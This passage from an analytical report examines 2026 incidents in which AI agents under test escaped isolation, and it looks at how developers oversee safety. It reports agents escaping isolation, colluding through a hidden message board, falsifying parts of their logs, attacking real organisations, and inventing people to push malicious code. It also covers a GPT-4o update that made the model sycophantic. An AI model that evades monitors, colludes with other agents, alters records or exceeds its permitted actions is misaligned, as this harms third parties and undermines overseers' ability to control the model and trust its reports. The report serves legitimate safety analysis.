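| The instructions and software that surround released models | Replaced by simpler versions | Reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, possibly more than a hundredfold |
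| A second model that reviews risky actions | Absent | Flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Running on much other internal work, but not on these tests | Alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Separation between agents | On, but failed | |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but failed | |
| Security alerts and incident response | Working, but slow to stop the tests | |

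The estimates in the last column probably overstate how well the missing safeguards would have worked. OpenAI trained its chain-of-thought monitors to better detect the behavior in this incident before testing them on it, which is like testing a guard model on its own training data. OpenAI also calls its results for the surrounding software and the reviewing model preliminary. Even so, the monitors had a good chance of catching the behavior, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

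OpenAI's judgment that the isolated environment was secure, made after testing it, links the first four rows. That judgment made running without the other safeguards seem acceptable. When it turned out to be wrong, nothing else was in place to catch the agents.

The two barriers that were on, the separation between agents and the isolation from the internet, both depended on an internal service that supplied software packages to all the agents. OpenAI had also used that service in training, where agents in May and June used it to leave each other messages and gained internet access that OpenAI did not intend. Some of the agents behind the July incident had trained during that period. OpenAI also found that agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more often over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded this. The weak service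 therefore undermined the isolation, and its use in training may have taught the model to look for ways around it.

### 1,200 agents that should have been alone

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

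Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the correct answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

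Communication can also let many more agents escape isolation. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, an average of 1.2 get out. If any agent that succeeds tells the rest, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 can get out, for an average of about 840. A developer who tested agents one at a time would underestimate the average number of escapes by a factor of 700.

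OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw the messages and the unintended internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Responders rebuilt the service, the tests resumed on July 7, and a new message board appeared the next day.

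The alert that ended the tests came on July 19, eight days after the breach began, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

Outside investigators had to rely on records that the agents had tried to alter. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but a falsified log would mislead both a monitor and an investigator who read it. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's response to the earlier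 warnings, so the account of those warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident without any break in isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. AISI had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers.

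In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

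By these counts, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

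The runs had no live monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

### One failure or several

ITPro wrote in August that all the incidents revealed so far involved Irregular's environment. The Record separates them, and the details bear it out:

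| | Irregular (Anthropic's runs) | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Closed, but agents got around the controls | Open on purpose |
| Blocking classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Live monitoring of the test | No | No | No |
| Obstacles in the task | Target out of reach in five of six runs | 198 tasks that no model had solved | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
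| Time from first harmful action to detection | 12 to 16 weeks | 8 days | 3 days |

By Irregular's own account, the incidents at its three customers were the same failure repeated. The incidents in the other two columns had different immediate causes, and closing Irregular's open connection would not have prevented them. In all three columns, the tests ran with the classifiers off and nobody watching live, and the tasks pushed agents to look for another route.

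The developers mostly emphasize the test environment. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. An operational failure explains how the models could reach real companies and why Mythos 5 could mistake them for fictional ones, but not why Opus 4.7 continued. OpenAI places more of the blame on model behavior, listing cheating, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorized communication alongside the missing safeguards.

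Some critics hold the companies responsible for poor security. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that misconfigurations "are unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. This explanation fits the Irregular cases best. Standards might also have made OpenAI act on its early warnings, but a rule against accidental internet access would not have applied to AISI's runs, where the access was intended.

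Others put more weight on the models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The strongest support for this view is that the same models appear in incidents in unrelated environments. Mythos 5 tried to spread harmful code through public software both at Irregular and at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol was involved at both Hugging Face and AISI. A model has the same tendencies in every test, so they can be a common cause of failures even when the environments share nothing else. They can't be the whole explanation, since harm followed in only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, though most of those runs probably never had an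 open connection.

Live monitoring is the only measure that would plausibly have helped in every case, and it needn't have spoiled the tests. Anthropic and AISI both say it could have revealed the problem sooner, and OpenAI estimates that live monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning.

### What the testers changed

AISI used to grant internet access by default and now requires a reason for it. It is also building monitors that can block actions outside a test's scope as they happen, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its vendors.

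OpenAI made the most extensive changes, and several address the dependencies that failed in July. It removed the shared package service from the research environment and now puts two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to escape. Since August, it has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It paused some training in the meantime.

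The new monitoring depends heavily on the chain of thought, which became less informative in GPT-6 Astra. A model that hid its intentions would probably leave less time between warning and harm than the agents in July did.

Outside review has also grown. OpenAI brought in its four outside assessors in November. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behavior.

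Much of this review depends on METR. Besides its work at OpenAI, it was in talks to review Anthropic's incidents, and AISI planned to have it review the UK runs. Having one organization look at all three would make the findings easier to compare, but an error in its methods could affect every review. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A second team with different tools and no continuing relationship with the developer could read a sample of the same transcripts, and differences between the two teams' findings would give some idea of what METR had missed.

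## One organization's incentives and culture

The developer decides which safeguards to build, how strict to make them, when a model is ready, and what METR and other outside teams can review. A few executives usually have the final say on these decisions. Pressure on them, or a mistake they all make, can weaken several safeguards at once, even if those safeguards share no base model, training data or software.

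### Decisions that reach every layer

Management shapes the whole stack through fairly ordinary decisions:

- It divides up the budget. Monitors use computing power that researchers could spend on training instead. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% on top of the compute that the monitored models use.
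- It sets the schedule. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams toward frequent tests instead of thorough ones.
- It chooses the thresholds for classifiers and probes, and the pass marks for tests.
- It decides where safeguards apply. OpenAI, for example, chose to run its hacking tests without classifiers.
- It writes the safety policy and judges whether the company has met it.

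Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also decide on any release or development plans that depend on it. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it.

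The chief executive and the officer are subject to some checks. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report a breach anonymously and can take it to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. The board and the Trust also see each risk report, but normally only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

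Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The group then sends recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

A company can be candid about its failures and still be the one judging how serious they were. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the added risk to be minimal in every case. That may well be right, but the same company had missed the deadline, and it then doubled the testing interval from three months to six.

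### One pressure on every threshold

Customers complain about false refusals, but many harmful answers never come to the developer's attention. Managers who respond to complaints will therefore tend to loosen the thresholds on all the safeguards.

Suppose three layers score every request. Harmless requests score around 0 and harmful ones around 3, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the layers' errors are independent. At first each layer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and misses 25% of harmful ones. Loosening a layer enough to cut its false refusals to 0.1% raises its misses to 54%.

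| Layers loosened | Harmless requests refused by the stack | Harmful requests that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| One | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Two | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| All three | 0.3% | 15% |

Loosening all three layers' thresholds cuts false refusals tenfold and lets through about ten times as many harmful requests. The layers' errors are still independent at the new thresholds, so measuring the correlation between them would not reveal a problem. The shared cause is the decision to move the thresholds, and a developer would see its effect only by comparing the stack before and after the change.

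Published policies contain mild versions of this pressure. In a footnote to the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if several temporary safeguards were safe enough, it would choose whichever would "minimize changes to customer experience". OpenAI's advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Both preferences are reasonable because they apply only once the safeguards are good enough. But the company often can't be sure what is good enough, and in doubtful cases both rules favor the option customers notice least.

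Developers are right to care about false refusals, since a safeguard that makes a product useless won't stay on for long. Better technology can ease the conflict between safety and usefulness, as it did for Anthropic's weapons safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI overruled the one check that had detected a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could be a safety problem for people seeking emotional support.

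OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI gave much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

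The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then reviewed the combined model in several ways:

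| Check | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including on behavior | Favored release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Favored release, and decided it |
| Expert testers who used the model by hand | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users | Could block a release, but did not test for sycophancy |

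OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward during training and as a measure in the user trial, so flattering answers could earn a higher reward and then improve the trial results. The offline tests didn't correct for this, because OpenAI used them to estimate how useful the model was to its users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The expert testers depended less on user approval because they compared the model's behavior with the company's written description of how its models should act, which discourages sycophancy.

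A made-up calculation shows how little the trial could add. Say there is a 20% chance beforehand that the update is too sycophantic. The user trial looks good 80% of the time whether it is or not, because users like both better answers and more flattering ones. A good trial therefore leaves the chance at 20%. Now suppose expert testers complain 60% of the time about a sycophantic model and 15% of the time about a sound one. After a complaint, the chance is

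(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

A manager who counts the checks sees two in favor and one against, but only the one against provided any information about sycophancy.

The decision was not obviously reckless at the time. The testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, though OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens. Neither account attributes the decision to a deadline or a competitor. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a shared idea of success can bias several checks than that commercial pressure makes companies ignore warnings.

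OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but hadn't made that work part of its release process. Its tests for deception and hallucination mostly tracked progress and did not block releases. After the rollback, it promised to let such behavior block a release on the basis of qualitative signs, even when user trials look good. The change is sensible, but the same leadership still decides how much weight those signs get.

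### Rewriting the safety policy

A safety policy can protect against a bad decision made under pressure, because it commits the company in advance. The protection is weaker if the company can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version in force in May 2025 was still firm. Anthropic wrote that if a new model became as capable as one that needed the stronger ASL-3 security standard, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

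Even that pledge had an exception, though many people read it as unconditional. In a footnote, the company wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors:

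| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models can show strong safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
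| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" sets a high bar: in version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table also leaves out the situation in which pressure to cut corners is probably greatest, when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic may also struggle to tell which situation it is in, and admits it will often lack the information.

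Anthropic defends the change by arguing that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might.

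The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's promises. Anthropic could always have changed its mind, as its defenders say, but under the old policy it would have had to do so publicly, when it wanted to continue without the required safeguards. Under the new policy, it can continue in most situations without breaking or changing its policy.

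In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish detailed risk reports every three to six months. If other developers' risks are a major part of its argument for continuing, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. In the cases where competition matters most, two bodies therefore have a say that the chief executive can't override.

Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required fully unredacted reports to reach at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff. The company attributes this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change leaves fewer people able to notice that a report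 omits something.

OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Its safeguards must also stay "more protective" than the other developer's, though they could be only slightly more protective.

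Either company could use its clause to lower its requirements for classifiers, monitoring and access controls in the same area at once. A competitor's decision could then weaken several layers at a company that shares no technology with it. Other companies' policies gave even less protection. Of the twelve policies METR compared in March 2025, eight set conditions for halting deployment and seven set conditions for halting development.

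Some standards are also unfinished when a company needs them. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the most dangerous level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite was meant to make the rules stricter, but the people writing them already knew which model they would apply to.

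### What happens before release

Safety policies mostly concern models that are about to reach the public. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, says in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He says this may have been a factor in some of the year's incidents but doesn't name any.

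Chan's remarks, made at a briefing in late September, are an informed outsider's judgment, not a measurement. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during the tests in which their models attacked other organizations. Chan has also worked with people at both companies, as lead author of a paper whose other authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder.

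Since the summer, OpenAI has extended its monitoring beyond training and tests to internal use of its coding tool, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In OpenAI's own replay of the Hugging Face incident, the expanded system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. If that is right, the monitoring was feasible, and the earlier gap came largely from a choice about where to use it.

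Departures are harder to interpret. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, left shortly after the company released GPT-5.6. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that OpenAI then placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models.

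That could help, because a safety team that sees a model only at the end has little time to change it. It also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the safeguards that may slow it. The early evidence here is somewhat reassuring. When OpenAI held back training runs in August, Glaese said the work would have to wait until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

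In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. A resignation like his is evidence that some insiders disagree strongly with management, but it is little evidence of how common that view is, since satisfied people rarely announce that they are satisfied.

### Companies that stopped themselves

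If commercial pressure always won, developers would never delay anything important. In 2026 they did so several times:

| Date | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's cyber tests | Models had broken into real organizations |
| August | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability |
| August | Two weeks of OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run on hold | Tighter standards after the Hugging Face breach and the Astra findings |
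| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needed more time to meet safety standards |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents these delays as deliberate pacing. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also asks for stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and says these requirements slow its releases.

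The September pause is the best evidence that a company can stop its own work. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then stopped valuable work for 11 days, although the model had gained only limited access. The July and August pauses are weaker evidence because they came during a public scandal, when stopping also protected the companies' reputations.

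OpenAI's "Control Room" system can halt further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to Chinese coverage of the company's November post. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. Central control lets an executive weaken every layer, but it also lets them stop everything quickly, which would be difficult for several independent teams.

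These cases don't reveal how often a company should have stopped and didn't. Companies get good publicity from pauses, but managers seldom announce that they refused a request for one. The GPT-4o decision became public only because the update failed after it had reached millions of people. All the pauses with a known length lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required a year's delay while a competitor moved ahead. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is harder to test than GPT-6 Astra was, so shelving one version didn't remove the underlying difficulty.

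### Who can overrule the company

Developers and governments have proposed several outside checks. The most useful way to compare them is by whether anyone outside management could stop a release that management wanted. The table shows their status in December 2026.

| Check | What it can do | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend delays or more safeguards | No, leadership decides |
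| OpenAI's board safety committee | Oversee safety decisions | Yes, by OpenAI's account, but it belongs to the organization |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Approve risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors | In those cases |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Publish criticism | No |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Examine models and records from inside | No right to do so that the companies have announced |
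| Audits under state law | Report on a company's practices | Not by themselves |
| White House accord | Set voluntary expectations | No |

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on working with AI developers. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the release.

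**Embedded evaluators** would work inside a company continuously, which should let them object earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September, two months before OpenAI brought in its outside assessors. Such evaluators could make it embarrassing to ignore a problem, which is sometimes enough. But a company that invites evaluators can usually stop inviting them, a worry that influenced some wording in METR's report on OpenAI.

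Illinois and California have both written independent audits into law, so a company can't cancel them. But auditors only report their findings, and a regulator or court has to act on them. An audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor applies. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would catch a missing risk report but not a thorough one that reached the wrong conclusion.

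A company that is audited against its own published policy can change that policy. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its duties under California and EU law, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those duties. The additional practices are probably still voluntary. Company frameworks have also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI, so a danger that the companies left out may also be missing from the laws meant to check them.

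Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. The accord could still help if customers or investors took an auditor's complaint seriously.

None of these gives an outsider a clear veto. Anthropic itself writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. National regulators could do this, and standards bodies or auditors could fill in temporarily.

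An outside veto helps only to the extent that the outsider's judgment differs from the company's. Suppose a company wrongly approves 10% of unsafe models, and a regulator who can block any release wrongly approves 30%. If their errors are independent, 3% of unsafe models get through both. If the regulator relies mostly on the company's tests and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the two-layer formula gives about 8.5%. A regulator who ran its own tests would therefore stop many more of the unsafe models the company approves than one with the same legal power who relied on the company's report.

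A regulator that covered every developer would also be a shared dependency. If it overlooked one kind of danger, every company could release a dangerous model with official approval. Companies would still need their own reviews, and their executives would have to remain willing to hold back a model that the regulator had approved.
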